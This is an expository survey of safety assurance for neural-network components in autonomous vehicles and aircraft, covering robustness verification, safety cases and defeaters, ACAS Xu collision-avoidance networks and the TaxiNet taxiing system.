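# Safety specifications and assurance cases for machine learning components in autonomous systems

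## What robustness, specifications and safety cases are

Safety assurance for autonomous systems means showing, with evidence, that a vehicle or aircraft able to act without a human operator will not cause unacceptable harm. A newer difficulty comes from learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. An engineer can read a rule and compare it with a requirement, but cannot check a network's millions of numerical weights this way.

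Researchers in neural network verification prove mathematical statements about a network, most often that its output stays the same when its input changes slightly. Safety engineers build arguments about the safety of the whole vehicle in its surroundings, and regulators use those arguments to decide whether to approve it. Getting from a proof about a network's inputs and outputs to a conclusion about the safety of people on the road takes several steps, which are often left implicit.

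### A shuttle and a pedestrian

A small driverless shuttle on a campus road might have a camera that takes ten pictures a second. A perception network turns each picture into a list of objects and their positions. A planner then chooses the vehicle's path or manoeuvre, in this case whether to carry on, slow down or stop. A controller converts that decision into brake pressure and steering angle.

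Suppose the shuttle travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres. Someone stands in the lane 26 metres ahead. The shuttle moves one metre closer for every picture in which the network misses that person. After fifteen misses in a row, braking starts with 11 metres left and the shuttle stops one metre short. After twenty, braking starts with 6 metres left and the shuttle hits the person at about 23 km/h.

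A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. For the shuttle, the hazard is being closer to a person in its lane than the distance it needs to stop. A system-level safety property is a condition on the behaviour of the whole vehicle in its surroundings, such as "the moving shuttle never touches a person". Such a property holds only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developers designed the system. For the shuttle, that might be the campus road in daylight at up to 36 km/h, and only on a dry surface, because the shuttle needs more than 10 metres to stop on ice.

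The shuttle also runs in a closed loop, meaning that its actions change what its camera records next. This makes a simple error rate a poor guide to safety. If a network misses one picture in ten, and each miss is independent of the last, it will practically never miss sixteen in a row. Another network might miss only one in a hundred, a tenth as many, but in runs of twenty because a certain coat blends into a certain hedge. A shuttle using that network will sooner or later hit the person in that coat.

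### Local robustness and how tools check it

Local robustness is a much narrower property. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give the usual definition. A network f is locally ε-robust at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

Here x is a particular input, such as a photograph, and ε is a small radius. The double bars denote distance, usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 2/255, every pixel may become brighter or darker by up to two of the 255 brightness steps, all at the same time. Where the output is a number, such as a steering angle, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) instead requires that it change by no more than a small δ. Neither formula includes the correct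 answer, so a robust network can still be wrong.

A toy network with two input pixels shows how robustness can be checked. The network computes a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and outputs "pedestrian" whenever the score a − b is above 0.05. At x = (0.6, 0.2) the score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the output is "pedestrian". If each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.1, a and b both stay positive and the score simplifies to 2x₂. Its lowest value is 0.2, which is still above 0.05, so the network is robust to these changes. It is not robust for ε = 0.2, because the score at (0.6, 0) is 0 and the output flips.

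An exact solver reaches such verdicts by working through the cases in which each "max" is active or zero. Two units give at most four cases, but n units can give 2ⁿ, which is why exact methods struggle with deep networks. Bounding methods avoid the case split by tracking ranges. For ε = 0.1, they find that a is between 0.6 and 1.0 and b is between 0.2 and 0.6, so the score is at least 0.0. This bound is below the threshold, so the method returns no verdict even though the network is robust. The bound is too low because the ranges allow a and b to take their worst values at different inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same dilemma for full-scale networks, where complete (exact) methods need exponential time and incomplete (bounding) methods lose precision with depth. A common remedy, branch and bound, splits the region into pieces and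 bounds each one. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.6 raises the lower bound to 0.1 in both halves, which completes the proof.

Sampling takes less computation but gives weaker assurance. With ε = 0.18, the toy network fails on about 1.4% of the square, and a hundred random points miss the failing region about one time in four. With thousands of pixels, that region can be a much smaller share of the space. Confidence intervals quantify the remaining uncertainty, but *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that sampling-based checks may still miss rare events.

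*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest of verification tools. The best tools combine fast bounding on graphics processors with branch and bound. One benchmark draws on image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. On 10,000 test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs, one such network classified 83.54% correctly. The winning tool certified 66.04% at ε = 2/255 and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on another 6.58%. For a network trained to withstand the larger radius of 8/255, accuracy was 57.19% and the certified share 35.49%. Size alone is no longer the barrier, since the contest includes a classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of its tasks alter only a single pixel. It is still difficult to make one network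 accurate, provable and large enough for a road scene. The contest's object-detection benchmark uses pictures of 52 by 52 pixels and a much reduced network.

A proof also applies to an idealised network. Many tools model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the vehicle's computer rounds numbers. The tools also have bugs. In the contest, the fourth-placed tool had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and the winner had one.

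### Local and global properties

A network that is locally robust at one photograph may not be robust at another. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that local specifications cover the input space only sparsely. A deployed network will very likely receive inputs far from all the tested ones. A global property, by contrast, covers every possible input.

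The obvious global version of robustness requires that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class. Only a network that assigns every input the same class can satisfy this. With ε = 2/255, for example, at most 128 steps of size ε or less turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road. Since no step may change the class, the two pictures must share a class, and the same argument applies to any other pair of pictures.

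Researchers have repaired the definition in several ways. Boetius and Leue describe one version that limits how much the output scores can change and another that adds an extra output meaning "not robust here". Athavale and colleagues require agreement only where the network's confidence in its class exceeds a threshold κ, so the class may change where confidence is lower. This is mathematically sensible, but someone must still decide what the shuttle does when confidence is low, which may be for an hour every day at dusk.

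Other global properties bear more directly on safety. A monotonicity property for a learned brake controller could require that commanded braking never increases as the measured distance to an obstacle grows. This is called a hyperproperty because checking it involves comparing two runs of the network. Tools can check properties over a whole input space when that space is small. One benchmark in the 2026 contest requires proofs over every state of nine control tasks, whose states have between two and six dimensions, while a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 dimensions.

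### Why "pedestrian" has no specification

A specification is a checkable statement of what a component or system must do, and under which assumptions. Engineers can write one for a network whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, because the requirement can be stated in terms of those quantities. The requirements for a camera network can't be stated in terms of its inputs, which are pixels. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) observed that image classifiers have no formal specification in the usual sense, because the ideal is to match the labels a human would assign, and nobody can write that down as a formula.

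A pedestrian is hard to define even in plain language. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) finds that the dictionary's "a person going on foot" does not settle what a detector should detect. A wheelchair user, for example, is not on foot. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) gives a better definition: a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. A human reader can use that definition, but it does not describe a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Attempts to do so run into what *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls the grounding problem. One can define a pedestrian through legs, torso, arms and head, but each of those is as hard to specify as the pedestrian was. Even the set of inputs is hard to describe. Every grid of pixel values is technically an image, *CAMUS* (2019)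 notes, but few of them make sense, and nobody can formally specify which ones do.

Local robustness can be specified without defining a pedestrian, which largely explains its popularity. A human labels one picture, and the formula extends that label to pictures that differ only slightly from it. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes robustness to perturbations as a low-level property with a natural mathematical form, which high-level requirements on perception lack. Being easy to formalise is a reason to study robustness, but it does little to show that robustness is the property safety needs.

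There are substitutes for the missing specification, but each has a limitation. The white paper treats the dataset as part of the specification, so any gap in the data becomes a gap in the requirement. Similarly, Cordeiro and colleagues note that because the inputs met in use have no precise definition, practitioners commonly approximate them with small regions around the training examples. *CAMUS* proposes including a simulator in the proof, since a simulator explicitly defines how to draw a pedestrian, but the guarantee then covers pedestrians only as that simulator draws them. The toolkit in *VERIFAI* (2019) tests perception inside the closed loop against a system-level property instead of specifying perception by itself.

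Engineers can also work backwards from the vehicle to a requirement on the component. For example, the shuttle's braking arithmetic implies that if a person stands in the lane 26 metres ahead, and the brakes decelerate the shuttle at 5 metres per second squared, the network must not miss that person in more than fifteen consecutive pictures. Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract, in which one component guarantees something on condition that the rest of the system does its part. A test team can check the requirement on labelled recordings, although nobody can prove it for every possible pixel grid, and a violation would affect the safety of someone on the road.

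### The safety case

The safety case is the document that is supposed to tie such pieces together. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. It is a type of assurance case that deals with safety. Standards shape its content. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, for example because perception has limits. An overlooked pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448.

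Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of templates for autonomous systems, name three elements. Claims are assertions about the system. Evidence is the factual material at the bottom. Arguments are the reasoning that links the two. To these, recent practice adds defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim or a step might be false. For the shuttle's braking system, with invented figures, a miniature case could run:

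- Claim: on the dry campus road, by day and at up to 36 km/h, the shuttle does not hit a person standing in its lane.
- Argument: it stops in time if the network reports the person at least 11 metres away and the brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared.
- Evidence: in 20,000 recorded approaches, the network reported every person by that distance.
- Evidence: in 300 track tests with a full load, the brakes delivered at least that deceleration.
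- Defeater: the recorded approaches include nobody in a wheelchair.

Two graphical notations are commonly used to draw such arguments as trees. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) labels the claims "goals" and the reasoning steps "strategies", while Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the terms in its name. The choice matters little for safety. Chen and colleagues note that GSN shows an argument's structure but gives little guidance on whether its evidence is good enough, that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made, and that the same criticism can apply to CAE.

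*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) is a manifesto that describes a method, also called Assurance 2.0, which tries to fix the reasoning itself. Each step should be deductive, so that the lower claims guarantee the upper one, with "side claims" added wherever the guarantee needs an extra condition. The shuttle's argument needs a side claim about braking delay. If 0.3 seconds pass between the network's report and full brake pressure, the shuttle covers 3 metres in that time and has 8 metres left, but it needs 10 to stop, so it can hit the person even if both pieces of evidence are true. A side claim that the delay stays below a tenth of a second would make the guarantee hold, once someone has measured the delay.

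That flaw is an undercutting defeater as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses the term, because it attacks an inference. An undermining defeater, such as the missing wheelchair users, attacks the evidence. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim itself is false, as a track test in which the shuttle struck a dummy would. Usage varies, and Bloomfield and Rushby also count inadequate evidence as undercutting.

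*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) likens defeaters in an argument to hazards in a system and treats the search for both as routine engineering. Investigation may refute a defeater, perhaps with new recordings that include wheelchair users. If it confirms the defeater, the team must change the case and possibly the shuttle, unless it judges the flaw insignificant and openly accepts it as a residual risk. However, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found the documentation of defeaters ad hoc and inconsistent. A short list of defeaters in a published safety case may therefore result from a thin search as easily as from a strong system.

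Assurance 2.0 also asks how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, for evidence e and claim c, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

The measure is near zero when the evidence is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Suppose the claim is that the shuttle's network detects everyone who uses the road, and the evidence is a proof of local robustness at most test pictures. A good network might yield that evidence with probability 0.8, and one that fails to detect wheelchair users with probability 0.6. The measure is then 0.2 / 1.4, or about 0.14. If the evidence were instead successful staged approaches with wheelchair users, and the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.1, the measure would be about 0.78. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements of low,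 medium and high. The comparison still shows that robustness evidence is weak on its own, because many unsafe networks would also pass.

### From a robust network to a safe vehicle

If a safety case uses local robustness as evidence for its top claim, that the vehicle is safe, the argument must link the two in four steps.

1. The output at the tested point is correct. Robustness spreads a label over the neighbourhood of a picture, and it spreads a wrong label just as well.
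2. The tested points represent use. Engineers call the probability distribution of the inputs a component will meet in use its operational profile. *The missing link* (2021) defines this distribution for a vehicle driving with one particular perception component. In a closed loop that detail matters, because a shuttle that brakes late records different pictures from one that brakes early. Test pictures from a human-driven car come from yet another distribution.
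3. The perturbations represent real disturbances. In the method of Huang and colleagues, the user chooses which changes to an image count. Rain, glare and a dirty lens do not shift each pixel independently by two brightness steps. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark on camera movement, which is closer to the road, but its example displacement is a hundredth of a millimetre. The shuttle covers that distance in a millionth of a second.
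4. The remaining component errors do not produce hazards in the closed loop. Some errors always remain, and their effect depends on when they occur, how long they last, and what the planner and the brakes do meanwhile.

Each step needs its own evidence, and a proof of local robustness provides none of it. We therefore need to know which of these four steps the evidence completes and what supports the others, whether we are assessing a collision-avoidance network, a camera used to steer an aircraft along a taxiway, a robotaxi fleet or a regulation that sets the terms of approval.

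## ACAS Xu, a neural network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions

Large commercial aircraft carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is its intended successor, and ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft, which can also advise turns. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to further states with known probabilities. They computed a score for every action in every state in advance and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the computer looks up the current state and selects the action with the best score.

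The table is too large for the memory of an aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table thinned by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting set of 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

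Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to that of the aircraft receiving the advice (the ownship), and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses which network to run based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five advisories and nine time values from 0 to 100 seconds.

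Because these inputs are physical quantities, engineers can specify the networks' behavior directly in terms of them, which they cannot do for an image network such as TaxiNet, a camera system for keeping aircraft on the taxiway. The 45 networks have become a standard test case for verification tools, but they are an early research prototype, so findings about them cannot be assumed to apply to a certified product.

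### Ten properties and two of them in full

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks and tried to prove each one. Some rule out missed alerts, and others rule out unnecessary or inconsistent alerts.

| Property | Situation and required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 |
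| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Violated on 35, held on 1 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | Held |
| 4 | Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way: not clear of conflict | 42 | Held |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held |
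| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | Held |

Property 3 applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost exactly towards the ownship (a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians), with the ownship's speed at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. For every such input, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score.

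Property 8 requires the network used when the previous advisory was weak left and 100 seconds remain until loss of vertical separation to give its lowest score to weak left or clear of conflict. It applies when the intruder is up to 60,760 feet away, behind and to the right (between −π and −0.75π radians), the headings differ by at most 0.1 radians, and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200 feet per second. The solver found an input for which the network violates this property and disagrees with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining.

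Unlike local robustness, these properties state which advice is acceptable, and they cover whole regions of encounters. But a specification that is easy to write can still be wrong. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, and Katz and colleagues then set the requirement aside, reporting that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

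Property 3 has the opposite weakness. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally, which counts as a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. The proof shows that the network raises an alarm in this situation, but the alarm comes too late to help. To prevent the near collision, the network would have had to turn the aircraft during the preceding minute.

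### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex, the solver the paper is named after, searches for an input that violates the property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. Each network has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs), the max(0, ·) units of the toy network in the first section. Each unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged, so trying every combination would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

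Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the incoming and outgoing values of each unit as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. A small example in the paper checks whether a network that adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x) can output at least 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1. The solver starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also raises the outgoing value of the first unit to 0.5. That unit's incoming value is still zero, so the solver raises it to match, which forces x to be 0.5. All the equations now hold, so the solver has found a solution without considering separate cases for whether each unit is active.

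Reluplex splits a unit into two cases, active and zero, only after repairing that unit five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other units, leaving many of them with only one possible state. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled the rest. Even so, property 1 took about 110 hours of computation across the networks. Tools have improved a great deal since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that tools had only 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. The benchmark was still in use at the 2026 contest.

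### The separate robustness queries

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the 45 networks. They picked five arbitrary points and checked whether the advisory could change within each of five radii between 0.01 and 0.1. Three points were robust at every radius. For the other two, the solver found a change within 0.05 but proved that there was none within 0.025.

These results establish little about safety because they don't show whether the advice at the five points is right or whether such points are typical of real encounters. A failed query is ambiguous, because the advice has to change somewhere between "clear of conflict" and "turn", and any point close enough to that boundary will fail. Katz and colleagues note that acceptable radii would have to be set separately for each point. They also formulated a global version, but could prove it only for small networks.

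### Searching backwards from collisions

None of this work models the aircraft's motion. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, put the networks into a closed loop with a model of flight and checked whether the system avoids collisions. The networks issue a new advisory every second. The assumptions favour the system: sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A system that fails under these conditions can't be expected to do better with noisy sensors and manoeuvring intruders.

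Positions, headings and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many encounters to check. Bak and Tran first changed the system slightly by quantising its state, or rounding it to a grid, before the network runs. Their coarsest grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, so a computer can run it on each one that matters.

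They then worked backwards from all near mid-air collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 cells. For each cell, they computed the states one second earlier from which an advisory could have led there, and ran the networks on rounded versions of those states. If the network would have issued that advisory, they kept the state and went back another second. A trail is harmless if it ends because no earlier states remain. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range, it is a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

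The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Rounding might have caused the failure, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding. The aircraft came just as dangerously close.

In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second (125 km/h) and a much faster intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. They start 61,462 feet apart at the same altitude. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path, and a calculation from the starting state that Bak and Tran list shows that the aircraft would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both flew straight. In the eighth second the network advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising weak or strong right turns until the ownship has turned by almost 90 degrees and is back in the intruder's path. After about a minute the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

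The danger comes from the sequence of advisories, in which each turn changes the network's next input and leads to another turn. It is therefore hard to identify a single advisory that caused this. After the first second of turning, the ownship could still have flown straight and missed the intruder by about 4,100 feet. None of the ten properties covers this encounter, so proving all ten would not rule it out. Adding more properties of the same kind would not obviously help, because whether a turn is safe depends on what the network will advise later.

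Another counterexample involves a slower intruder and lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the near collision, the advice changes from weak left to strong right as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and the number encoding its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. A local robustness proof would miss it because robustness is defined by the distance between input numbers, and these two are far apart even though the intruder has barely moved. That distance must match physical distance for the proof to apply to flight.

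Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million encounters contained about 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07. These figures don't estimate the risk per flight, because the encounters were drawn uniformly from the permitted range, which includes many combinations of speeds that may be rare in real airspace. Designers of collision avoidance systems usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system, and a system can reduce that number while causing a few near collisions itself. A safety case that relies on this comparison should make that clear, because a reduction in collisions overall doesn't show that the system never turns one aircraft into another.

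The closed-loop method can also prove safety in a narrower domain. Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, used a finer grid, and proved in 32 minutes that the quantised system avoids all near collisions under their assumptions. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system. The proof covers only the quantised version, so an aircraft would need to include the rounding step for the proof to apply. Bak and Tran suggest that this step could be attractive for certification, since a network behind it behaves like a large lookup table.

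### Deriving the specification from a safe envelope

Single-step properties can guarantee safety over time only if they account for how the aircraft moves. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method for choosing such properties, called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. The envelope usually permits several actions, and the network chooses among them.

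Their simplest example is a car that follows another, and the shuttle approaching a standing person is the special case in which the vehicle ahead has speed zero. Let p be the gap, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative while it closes), B the strongest braking and T the time between decisions. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits keeping the current speed only if

2B(p + Tv) > v².

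For the shuttle, B is 5 metres per second squared, v is −10 metres per second and T is a tenth of a second. The condition becomes 10(p − 1) > 100, so the shuttle may continue for another tenth of a second only if the person is more than 11 metres away. A similar condition applies to other accelerations.

A human then uses a theorem prover to prove, once, that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves. Here the invariant is p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², which means there is still room to stop. From this proof, VerSAILLE derives a specification that requires the network to output a permitted action for every input that satisfies the invariant. A verification tool can check this without simulating any motion. If the network passes, each action leads to another state that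 satisfies the invariant, so the check covers the next action too.

Like property 3, this is a single-step property, but it comes with a proof that satisfying it at every step is enough. Katz and colleagues had no such proof for their ten properties. Within the limits of the physical model, this property also addresses the fourth step in the first section's chain of inference, from component errors to hazards.

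Teuber and colleagues applied the method to a vertical counterpart of the ACAS Xu prototype, whose networks advise pilots to climb or descend. Other researchers had already proved a safe envelope for such manoeuvres. Of the eight networks tested, one for each previous advisory other than clear of conflict, only those for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. For each of the other six, the tool listed every region of inputs in which the network left the envelope, finding between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network. Leaving the envelope does not always lead to a collision, since the envelope may be stricter than necessary, but Teuber and colleagues also give concrete encounters. In one, the network first advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, then reverses it to a descent at the same rate, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

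The two positive results hold only if the intruder is in level flight and the encounter begins in a state that satisfies the invariant. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found failures in these two networks as well. Like the earlier work on the envelope, the analysis leaves out clear-of-conflict advisories, so "safe" means that the network's active instructions do not lead to a collision. A network that fails to give a needed alert could still pass. A safety case would need separate evidence about missed alerts and about whether real aircraft respond as quickly as the model assumes.

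VerSAILLE's counterexamples can also help repair a network. A network trained for the car-following task took unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, some of which led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting more of the training runs in the unsafe regions, and then proved it safe except at very small gaps, where a backup controller could brake. In another experiment, they trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind. The airship didn't crash in 30,000 steps of testing, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which random testing almost never produced.

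The method requires a safety envelope. Aircraft encounters and car-following have well-understood equations of motion, but proposals for road planners, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, must also include assumptions about what other drivers will reasonably do.

### The network in the proof and the network on board

The Reluplex and VerSAILLE proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer on the aircraft rounds, so even the order of operations can change a result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different outputs for the same network.

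*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output that the deployed network actually computes, on hardware that may vary the order of operations from run to run. To show that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. A sum like the one above can trigger this change. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such networks.

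They designed these networks to deceive, so the result doesn't show that rounding has invalidated any proof about ACAS Xu. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only where two scores are almost equal. But developers can't assume this in a safety case, especially if the network comes from a supplier they have no reason to trust. Reluplex is another source of error because the solver itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at intervals and corrected it when it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

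In Assurance 2.0 terms, inferring that the deployed network has a property because the verifier proved it requires a side claim about the onboard computer. The result of Szász and colleagues is an undercutting defeater for any case without that claim. A team could support the claim by fixing the hardware and software, bounding the rounding error, and proving the property with a margin larger than that bound. The organisers of the verification contest met a milder form of the same problem. Since 2026, as Ladner and colleagues explain, they have checked reported counterexamples in one fixed version of the software, but the verdict still depends on the implementation when an output lies extremely close to the boundary.

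Another option is to run the network on every grid point, which is feasible for small grids. Christensen and colleagues did this with simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. Wherever a network disagreed with the original table, they stored the correct entry in a small additional table, which the system checks first. In the best configurations, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the network and small table together matched the original at every grid point and used far less memory. Because the check runs the network itself, it accounts for rounding errors, provided the aircraft uses the same arithmetic. Inputs between grid points need a separate argument or a rounding step like Bak and Tran's.

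Earlier researchers had set out an assurance case for a hybrid of this kind in Goal Structuring Notation. Its central argument is that the table is the specification, so exact agreement with the table counts as complete verification. The table itself must still be justified. Teuber and colleagues point out that earlier work had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe, and a network that perfectly reproduced an unsafe table would also reproduce its collisions.

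## TaxiNet, a camera system for keeping aircraft on the taxiway

TaxiNet is the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway or runway. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, it receives pictures, which come from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each picture it estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance in metres to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller converts these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position.

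In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied a 24-layer version of the network. On 11,108 pictures from Boeing, its estimates were wrong by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average. Boeing also supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centreline, because it would then be off the taxiway. It must also never point more than 35 degrees away from the centreline, because it would then be difficult to manoeuvre.

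Both are system-level properties, and a test team can check them in a simulator or on the tarmac without defining what a taxiway looks like. They are hard to connect to a network whose input is a picture of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers.

### Replacing the camera and the network with probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues did not try to verify the network itself. They replaced the camera and the network together with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state of the aircraft. To keep the table small, they sorted positions into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and headings into left, straight and right, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees of the centreline. They then counted how often the network's estimate fell into each band. The result is a confusion matrix, which developers routinely compute for classifiers anyway. For the heading it looks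 like this:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

A similar matrix covers the position. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined both matrices with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement to get a discrete-time Markov chain, which moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then adds up the probabilities of all paths that lead to a failure.

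One such path, which can be worked out by hand, starts with the aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. Multiplying the published probabilities gives a 61% chance that the controller continues straight, a 27% chance that it turns right and a 12% chance that it turns left. After a right turn, the aircraft is one band to the right and points right. The controller should now turn back, but has a 20% chance of continuing straight, which takes the aircraft into the outermost band. There, the controller has a 17% chance of continuing straight again, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The path has a probability of 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%. The corresponding path on the left adds almost nothing, because the network recognises left headings much better. PRISM can do the calculation for 30 decisions in less than a tenth of a second.

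The size of the network does not affect this calculation, since a network with a billion weights would produce a table of the same size. The method also connects the component's errors to hazards for the vehicle, which robustness proofs do not do. It relies on measuring how often the network is wrong, so the result can only be as good as the pictures used for that measurement.

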